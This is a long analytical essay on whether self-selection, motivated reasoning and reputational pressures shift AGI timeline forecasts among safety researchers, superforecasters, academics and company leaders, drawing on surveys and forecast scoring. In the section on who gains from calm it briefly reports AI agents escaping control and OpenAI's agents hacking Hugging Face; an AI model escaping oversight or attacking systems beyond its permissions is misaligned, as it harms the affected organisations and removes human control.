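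AI Impacts guessed that selection explains at most the full gap of about two decades, because wishful thinking and the planning fallacy would also widen it. The effect of selection could be larger than that if expertise made AGI researchers more cautious, which would hide some of it. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could shift forecasts in either direction.

### What each explanation predicts

Self-selection and motivated reasoning both produce a group with short timelines, but they make different predictions about its members:

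| | Self-selection | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Recruits already expect AGI sooner than their peers do | Recruits have much the same timelines as their peers |
| After joining | Their dates move no more than outsiders' dates | Their dates move earlier than outsiders' dates |
| After leaving | No change | Dates move later |
| After a pay rise or grant | No change | Dates move earlier, or bad news moves them less |

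A pay rise would be the cleanest test of motivated reasoning because, unlike a new job, it brings no information about AI. A grantmaker could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups self-selected in the same way, so if their timelines later diverged, the cause would probably be the grant or what the winners learned while spending it.

To find out whether working in safety shortens people's timelines, researchers would have to follow individuals, because a group's average can change when people leave. If 20 of the 45 safety workers who don't expect AGI soon decide the work isn't urgent and quit, the share who expect it soon rises from 53% to 67%. A survey of those who remained would make it look as if working in safety had shortened their timelines.

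### Surveys of people who work in safety

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median date for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. That spring, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These happen to be almost the same two dates as in AI Impacts' much older data.

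The differences between the definitions partly offset each other. The panel's AGI needs to do only non-physical work, which should make it arrive sooner. But it must outperform nine in ten professionals at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median would be in the late 2050s.

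The safety leaders also agreed with each other much more closely than the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The middle half of the leaders' dates ran from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half of the researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to one commenter's reading of the graph. Selection would narrow the range and move it earlier, but so would deference. titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, commented that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders.

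Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked safety researchers and other experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86, academics 3.18 and people in industry 2.93. Safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 compared with 2.40 for academics. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

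Field also asked when people *wanted* AGI, and the safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". If they were simply believing what they hoped for, they should have expected AGI later than other people did. But wanting their own work to matter could still have biased them toward short timelines.

### Asking the same people twice

Field built the questionnaire partly from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022. The interviews give some evidence of what people believe before they start working on AI safety. About 22% of those who thought AGI would happen were working on long-term safety or had some interest in it, and interest was lower among those who expected AGI later. Nobody who thought AGI would never happen expressed interest, but Gates usually didn't ask them about it.

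This is what self-selection predicts, although being interested doesn't mean someone will change careers. Gates contacted most of the researchers again about five months later. None of those who had been interested reported doing anything new at work because of the interview. However, 42 of the 82 who replied said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If one conversation can do that, several years in a safety group probably can too, whether through good arguments or social pressure.

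In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) compared the timelines that 49 AI researchers, most of whom stayed outside safety, gave in 2016 and 2019. The group's median moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. If anyone had followed safety workers over the same three years and found their predicted dates moving earlier, selection alone could not have explained the difference.

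In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to estimate how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, even though superforecasters presumably have less at stake in AI. A safety worker who came to see AI as more important over those months may therefore have been reacting to the same news as the superforecasters.

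The longest record of people changing their views after joining a group comes from effective altruism, though it covers cause priorities rather than AI timelines. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. About 23% of all respondents therefore moved towards these priorities after joining. *Have EA priorities changed over time?* reports some movement away from global poverty, based partly on people who answered in both 2015 and 2017.

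In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47% of highly engaged members gave top priority only to a cause concerned with the long-term future, compared with 26% of less engaged members. A single survey can't show whether involvement changed members' minds or people who already cared about the long term became more involved.

### Worried forecasters and absent sceptics

Selection also affects the forecasters whom critics treat as neutral. After a tournament in which superforecasters saw much less danger from AI than specialists did, one commenter suggested that only people who already saw a risk became safety researchers. Another replied that forecasters who became worried might have left forecasting for safety work. Eli Lifland is a possible example. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that he helped lead Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, and later worked on *AI 2027*.

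This matters more when the outside group is small. In the example of 10,000 researchers, the share who expect AGI soon falls only from 10% to 9.6% (950 of 9,905) among those who stay out of safety. But if 40 of 200 forecasters expect AGI soon and half of those 40 leave, the share among the remaining forecasters falls from 20% to 11%. This problem can therefore distort the results of small forecasting panels, but it should have little effect on surveys of thousands of AI researchers.

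Sceptics who stay out of the field also leave their arguments undeveloped. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into the opposing arguments. A fellow member of Samotsvety compared this to Christian apologetics. Someone who finds the case silly will rarely spend years rebutting it, so the believers usually seem to win the debate.

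Sempere was mainly disputing very high estimates of catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070, but the argument also applies to timelines. A MIRI employee replied that machine-learning researchers far outnumber safety researchers and have a strong incentive to publish good counterarguments. The employee also thought that selection usually means spending a little longer looking for counterarguments, and doesn't make arguments impossible to judge. The point about incentives is more convincing for timelines than for catastrophe, because academics earn credit for showing what current AI can't do.

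*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model by the economist Philip Trammell that explains why believers can feel so secure. Suppose an argument has five steps, each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it, and anyone unconvinced stops listening. Of 1,000 people, 410 hear the fifth step and 328 accept it. The believers see that 80% of those who heard the whole argument agree with them, although only 33% of the original 1,000 do. They also find that each sceptic gave up at a step that most people accept.

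One reader answered that he had spent about four years reading critics of AI risk and thought they hardly addressed the main points. He was right to check, since the percentages would be the same whether or not the argument was sound.

### Selection by companies, employers and funders

People who think AGI is impossible are unlikely to apply to a company that exists to build it. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares quoting OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on long-term AI to quoting philosophers of religion as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. But the companies' high pay should weaken this effect, because sceptics will also take jobs that could make them millionaires. If believers are only three times as likely as others to join a company, the 10% in the example becomes 25% instead of 53%. Safety groups pay less, so belief should have more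 influence on who joins them.

Employers and funders then choose among the applicants. If safety groups are twice as likely to hire an applicant who expects AGI soon, the ratio of entry rates rises from 10 to 20, and the share with short timelines rises from 53% to 69%. The employer may have a self-interested reason for this preference even if every employee reasons honestly. Yudkowsky has suggested that Open Philanthropy chose applicants who already agreed with it, which would favour later dates in the same way.

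Event invitations can also select for particular beliefs. One commenter complained that the organisers of the 2026 summit had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, given them memos by prominent members of that circle, and then presented the survey results as what safety leaders think. An organiser accepted that the group was selected for its beliefs but thought the memos had influenced the answers less than the commenter implied.

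### When selection and motive combine

A person can join the field because she honestly expects AGI soon and develop a motive afterwards, once her salary, friends and reputation depend on the subject being urgent. The motive may only make her slower to lengthen her timeline, without shortening it. Suppose she and a university researcher both expect AGI in 2032, and AI progress then stalls for a year. He moves his forecast to 2037, but she moves hers only to 2034. Selection explains why she started at 2032, and motivated reasoning may explain the three-year gap that opened after the stall, but a survey taken before the stall would find no difference between their forecasts.

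A newcomer to AI safety who wants to fit in could shorten her timeline to match a consensus that doesn't exist. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought their colleagues generally did.

Existing surveys cannot separate these effects. The surveys of safety workers record their current beliefs but not what they believed before they joined. The studies that surveyed the same people more than once did not compare those who entered safety with those who stayed out. Differences in question wording could also explain much of the gap between groups. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found that people gave timelines 57% shorter when asked for the year matching a given probability than when asked for the probability by a given year.

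Safety fellowships could collect better evidence with little effort by asking every applicant for their AI timeline before deciding whom to accept, then asking both accepted and rejected applicants again every year. The first answers would show how strongly applicants self-select by timeline, and the later ones would show whether the two groups' timelines changed differently.

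## Pressures toward longer timelines

In a 2019 reply to Jessica Taylor's essay, Scott Alexander said that a critic could have written an equally compelling one about bias towards long timelines. Several pressures favor longer timelines. Predicting AGI soon can damage a career, and some people who expected it have kept quiet because they thought it was dangerous to say so. Others would lose money or a job if AGI arrived soon.

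### Sounding like an enthusiast

An academic who predicts AGI within ten years risks looking gullible to the colleagues who review her papers and grant applications. After funding for AI collapsed in the late 1980s, many researchers called their work "machine learning" or "informatics" to avoid the term "AI".

In 2016, Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group. On the page explaining its grant, it wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the problem of giving AI the right values. Some were reluctant to do safety research because they feared being associated with MIRI. These researchers were avoiding a topic rather than adjusting their forecasts, but anyone that cautious would probably hesitate to announce short timelines too.

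The fear has probably faded since, because a young professor who worries about AI today shares that worry with eminent researchers. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, only Yann LeCun is not deeply concerned about AI's risks (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Fear of embarrassment can also move the date a person announces without changing what she believes. Suppose that each year by which her announced date turns out too early costs her $a$ in reputation, and each year by which it turns out too late costs her $b$. Let $F$ be the probability she gives to AGI arriving by the announced date. Moving the date a little later saves her $a$ per year if AGI has not arrived by then, and costs her $b$ per year if it has. She should stop where the two balance:

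$$a(1-F) = bF \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the costs are equal, she announces her median. If she believes that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, other costs give these dates:

| Cost of a year too early, compared with a year too late | Probability of AGI by the announced date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 3.8 |
| Equal | 50% | 6.6 |
| Twice | 67% | 10.4 |
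| Five times | 83% | 17.0 |

A forecaster who expects more criticism for a date that proves too early than for one that proves too late may name a date later than her median. If her median is seven years and she says "seventeen years", a listener who takes that as her median will be wrong about her belief by a decade. Nobody has measured how the two kinds of criticism compare, and the balance need not favour late dates. AI Impacts found that public predictions were about a decade earlier than survey answers, which suggests that many enthusiasts do not mind standing out.

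### The cost of a missed date

Safety advocates have a particular reason to fear failed predictions, because one group's mistake can discredit the others. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2025 that he had disapproved of the title *AI 2027*. He thought it gained short-term attention but would lose credibility in 2027, harming people who had been more cooperative. If he is right, other safety groups have a reason to persuade bold forecasters to choose a later date or none.

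Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained in time, and that he had preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Yudkowsky's objection alone might therefore have removed the year from the title of the best-known short forecast, without changing the forecast itself. Another commenter thought the title hardly mattered, because nobody will hold it against the team if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and calling it "AI 2029" would not have protected them from criticism otherwise.

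Some researchers avoid discussing timelines for other reasons. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Rohin Shah wrote that technical work needs little more than the belief that AGI could come soon, and that arguing about dates polarises people and wastes time. He therefore ignores timelines where he can. If researchers with short timelines avoid the discussion more often than those with long ones, the public will hear later dates than researchers expect.

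### Keeping short timelines private

A commenter in the same discussion recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was very dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy significantly affected what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled at the time.

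This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, and the commenter had promised confidentiality and so could not name anyone or give details. But the motive is plausible. The secrecy also differs from the kind Taylor complained about. Her AI organisation announced its short timelines but hid its reasons, which could help it raise money. The hosts of the 2018 talk hid their timelines, so they could not have used them to attract donors from the public.

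President Trump's comments in September 2026 resemble the reaction the hosts feared. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes a post in which he predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China and that he should not stifle growth. Nobody can say whether safety advocates' forecasts contributed to his view.

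A researcher who had published work on short timelines had worried that investors would pour money into the race, but found that the venture capitalists who took notice mostly wanted to back start-ups building on existing models. Nearly all of them could not afford to invest in the largest labs. The researcher also found that people who came to take short timelines seriously usually began to worry about AI's dangers, but acknowledged that worried people may have been more likely to get in touch. Someone else argued that people who expect AGI very soon should say so loudly, so that others can act in time and can correct them if it doesn't come.

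If experts with short timelines keep quiet about them, the apparent consensus can shift later even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts expect AGI in 2030 and 60 expect it in 2050, for an average of 2042. If half of the 2030 group say nothing, the average stated date is 2045.

### What the MIRI grant signalled

Funders also have reputations to protect. Another commenter in that discussion had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy's staff asked them about funding AI research, and that the staff feared associating with MIRI would damage their own credibility. As evidence, the commenter said that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure for signalling reasons.

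According to its grant page, Open Philanthropy considered anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible for MIRI, and it gave $500,000, a third of the maximum. It chose the amount partly as a signal, picking the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The grant was hardly a public snub, since MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest it had ever received.

The funder judged MIRI mostly on the quality of its research. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed MIRI's recent work, and one of the funder's staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research agenda. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also counted MIRI's unusually pessimistic view of AI accidents in MIRI's favour, because it wanted a range of approaches in the field.

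The grant is a poor example of a funder resisting short timelines. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's main research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, so taking that scenario more seriously would have weakened the funder's case for MIRI's research.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), a large grant to MIRI in 2016 might have looked like a stronger endorsement than Open Philanthropy intended, particularly because it had made few other grants in the area. By 2017 it had made several more, so it was less worried about how a large grant would look. A leading machine-learning researcher had also reviewed MIRI's work very positively. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as in 2016. Concern for appearances therefore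 affected the 2016 grant, but neither grant page mentions a wish to make AGI look distant.

### Who gains from calm

A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to describe its product as ordinary. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hong reports that Huang called safety concerns legitimate but treated them as an engineering problem, and wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws before writing new ones for AI. Huang also suspected that AI leaders who issue warnings had "ulterior reasons". He has an obvious motive himself, because Nvidia sells the chips most AI companies depend on and a slowdown would cost it sales. But he wouldn't benefit from saying that AGI is far off, since his customers buy chips partly because they expect AI to become much more capable.

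LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped control, and that many people in AI safety had an agenda to push. He has one too, because his new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and it will find investors more easily if they think those models have limits. However, years before he founded the company, he was already telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off.

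US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management after the company's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He told Axios that AI labs must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). If the problem is bad management, the administration has less need to impose rules on an industry it wants to grow. But Bessent also said that the United States would propose a joint warning system with China for AI incidents, so he evidently thought some of the risks were real.

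None of these three statements is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Trump's post shows that a politician can oppose regulation while expecting enormous changes from AI, so wanting to avoid regulation doesn't necessarily lead people to expect AGI later.

A contract once gave Microsoft a much more direct interest in the date of AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim to have reached it. The terms, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his history of the clause, also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft therefore stood to lose from an early declaration of AGI.

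The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. The change offers a rare test of whether the clause had made Microsoft's executives more sceptical. If it had, their timelines should have shortened after April by more than those of executives elsewhere. But the clause rewarded a late declaration of AGI, so an executive could have privately expected AGI in 2028 and planned to argue about the definition when it came.

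### Threatened jobs and low base rates

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, describes its potential market as the wages people now earn. These total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, according to its website, as quoted by Fortune. Many people who earn those wages have reason to hope Mechanize fails. A translator with a mortgage may remember the absurd machine translations she has seen and forget the good ones. Professors, journalists and professional forecasters could also lose work to AI, so this motive may affect the people whom the public treats as neutral.

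Researchers could look for motivated reasoning toward longer timelines by comparing people who know the same amount about AI but whose jobs are more or less exposed to it. A gap in their timelines would still be hard to interpret, because workers in exposed jobs, such as translators, also know about difficulties in their work that outsiders overlook.

Forecasters who learned their craft on elections and wars have a professional habit that favours late dates. They start from the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Suppose a forecaster knows only that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded after $n = 70$ years. A standard rule, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely, gives the probability of success within the next $m$ years as

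$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

This reasoning gives a 12% chance by 2036 and a median of 2097. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy used a more elaborate version and got a median after 2100.

Starting from a base rate is sensible and need not reflect a motive, but forecasters err if they give too little weight to evidence about AI itself, as superforecasters seem to have done. Someone who has built a reputation by resisting exciting claims may also find it harder to accept one that is true.

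### The argument over MIRI and Mechanize

In early 2026, two groups with opposite interests faced the same accusation. The dispute began with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Mechanize's founders (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The essay attacked a book in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, arguing that the book relied on parables and made no predictions testable on existing AI systems.

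EA Forum commenters on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* soon began discussing financial incentives. Nick Laing found the arguments reasonable but couldn't read them in good faith, because the founders' business depended on accelerating AI. Yarrow Bouchard answered that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Bouchard argued that donations would stop if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low, and doubted that their skills were useful elsewhere.

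Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, replied that these salaries were unremarkable in the AI industry. He estimated that an OpenAI researcher working on dangerous capabilities would start on $310,000–460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Another commenter pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

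Barnett largely agreed about the sums of money. He thought Yudkowsky could easily earn $600,000 doing something unrelated to AI risk, and admitted that he stood to profit far more from his own views. But he had been publicly sceptical of AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and he thought friends and colleagues influence people's opinions much more than money does. One reader replied that this showed he wasn't lying, but didn't rule out motivated reasoning.

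Kwa makes the stronger argument about money. A motive depends on what a person would lose by changing their mind, and an AI founder could lose a potential fortune while Yudkowsky might lose little. A donor had given Yudkowsky cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his views. But both men held their opinions before the money was at stake, Yudkowsky since about 2005, so money could at most have made them slower to revise those opinions. Another commenter observed that both sides gain if people think AI is important, and that neither would earn nearly as much by campaigning against malaria.

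All of this is much more about how dangerous AI will be than about when it will arrive. Mechanize's founders agree that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, but their timelines have differed widely. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation at Epoch AI, the research group where they used to work, Barnett said that he was probably among its most aggressive forecasters and Ege Erdil its most conservative. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. The podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* describes both Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as expecting AGI in 2045 or later.

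Barnett and Erdil would both profit from the company's success, so that incentive can't explain why they disagree about timelines. Erdil's late date is also awkward for a founder seeking investment to automate all work, so it deserves somewhat more attention than the same forecast from someone with no financial stake.

### Whether the pressures cancel out

Bouchard disliked accusations of motivated reasoning because they are so easy to make against the accuser. Both sides have motives, but those motives may not be equally strong. Counting them doesn't help, since one strong pressure can outweigh five weak ones.

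Suppose that pressures towards early dates move a group's median forward by $E$ years, and pressures towards late dates move it back by $L$ years. The published median is then

$$\text{published date} = \text{unbiased date} + L - E$$

The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2033. They would report that date if their unbiased date were 2033 and the pressures toward shorter and longer timelines were equal. They would also report it if their unbiased date were 2038 and the pressures moved it 8 years earlier and 3 years later, or if it were 2028 and the pressures moved it 3 years earlier and 8 years later. Readers can't tell which is true from the published date alone, and no study has measured either pressure.

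Even if the pressures toward shorter and longer timelines were equal on average, they would affect different people. If half of all forecasters were five years too early and the other half five years too late, the average would be right, but a journalist who called only safety groups or only professors could still be misled.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much fear of embarrassment lengthens the timelines people publish. They could ask a large group of experts for their timelines and tell a random half that their names would appear beside their answers. If the named half gave a median three years later than the anonymous half, the estimated effect would be three years. The experiment would miss anyone who refused to answer, as the hosts of the 2018 talk did, and any motive that had already changed what people believe.

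## How the forecasts of each group scored

Researchers can measure a forecast's error once the outcome is known, but they can't tell from the predicted date alone which way the forecaster was biased. If a motive shortens timelines, people with a stake in early AGI should expect faster progress than occurs and forecast less accurately than people without a stake. AGI has not arrived, so researchers can only score forecasts of smaller things, such as test results, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do.

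Even then, a group can be both biased and accurate. Suppose the evidence available to everyone points to 2034 for some milestone, which then arrives in 2030. A disinterested forecaster says 2034 and is four years late. Another, whose hopes pull her date forward by three years, says 2031 and is only one year late. If $s$ is the error that everyone shares, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the errors that motives add in each group, the difference between the groups' errors is

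$$(s + b_1) - (s + b_2) = b_1 - b_2$$

Comparing the groups therefore removes the error they share and leaves the three-year gap. But the same gap would appear if the second forecaster knew more about AI. A group with good scores may still be biased, but the scores can show that its forecasts weren't too early, which matters more to someone who has to plan around them.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and could win prizes for giving well-argued reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

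By 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions, four of them about AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on the result that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
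| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On average, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred a 9.7% chance, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. The specialists presumably had more to gain from rapid progress in AI, so the motive theory predicts that their forecasts would be less accurate than the superforecasters'.

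The last column gives each result's likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be their product, about 65. They are not independent, because all four probably stem from language models improving much faster than most people expected. If the four results count as a single event, the evidence favours the specialists by only about three to one.

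Specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate because AI progressed so fast. On the tournament's climate questions, specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and specialists 600,000.

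Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so short-run scores are of little help in deciding whose long-range worries to trust.

The samples were also small. Only five AI specialists forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on superintelligence, would say that AGI exists. Their median probability that he would say so by 2030 was 9%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters.

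### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

The respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey resembled the people whom critics accuse. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. There were 421 respondents, mostly recruits from X and AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Around the end of 2024, they forecast where various measures would stand a year later:

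| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
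| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters overestimated two of the seven rows and underestimated the other five, though only slightly for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. If they had talked themselves into short timelines, they should have overestimated most rows. Their median forecast was also too low on a question about danger, where critics expect safety advocates to exaggerate. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

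Part of the Cybench error arose because some respondents thought companies wouldn't publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The revenue error is harder to explain. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even someone who tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

The forecast in the last row looks most like wishful thinking. Safety advocates want the public to worry about AI, and the median respondent expected about three times as many worried Americans as there were. However, many respondents may have just picked a small round number.

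Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the others did. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The similar accuracy is weak evidence against the idea that short timelines go with poor judgement. Ajeya Cotra came third. By 2026, most people thought her bio anchors report had forecast transformative AI too late.

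No disinterested group answered the same questions, so the survey can't show whether superforecasters would have done better or worse. The respondents were also volunteers.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), several groups answer the same questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, who answered in August and September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one of them, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

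AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, although formally validating the result could take several years. The experts had given this a 60% chance of happening by 2040, so they weren't exactly wrong, but spreading that 60% evenly over the 15 years would put only 4% on the first year.

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 were much further off. Todd reports that the survey covered more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and that their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. If the September result holds, that was about 28 years too late. AI Impacts' previous survey, by Grace and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. The two medians imply that AI would surpass people at every task seven years before it solved a famous maths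 problem. Researchers' long-range dates evidently depend a lot on which achievement they are asked about.

The groups gave nearly the same forecasts on one recent question. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% reliability would be at the end of the year. The horizon then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

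By then the superforecasters no longer had the longest timelines of any group. Their median date for AGI, under the panel's demanding definition, was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, their date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the specialists'.

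#### When AI will match superforecasters

Superforecasters have a personal stake in forecasts of when AI will match them, because such AI could take their work. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with them. In early 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). That date shows no sign of a wish to protect their jobs. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several models were statistically level with them.

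Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this means. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores date from 2024, that AI models now answer different questions, and that many of these concern weather, sport and financial data. With new models entering every two weeks, one could also pass by luck. Many superforecasters who gave early dates had made the same objections, so they were partly predicting that the test would be easy to beat. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that AI has not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. The criticisms of the test are reasonable, but the company would lose customers if everyone accepted the Institute's result.

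#### What exactly people forecast

The wording of one of the panel's questions also caused trouble. It asked people to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the Institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread the question too. The Institute corrected its report but maintained that its main findings stood. Someone who expects rapid progress might still expect the panel to deny it, so a score on this question partly measures that person's opinion of the other panellists.

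The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. In a survey shortly afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labour. Here too, a critic could reach quite different verdicts on superforecasters depending on which figure they used.

### Todd's ranking and its rivals

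Benjamin Todd's ranking covers the widest range of groups. In it, superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and company leaders were slightly too early. Todd has an interest in this result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a ranking that puts cautious forecasters last makes him look good.

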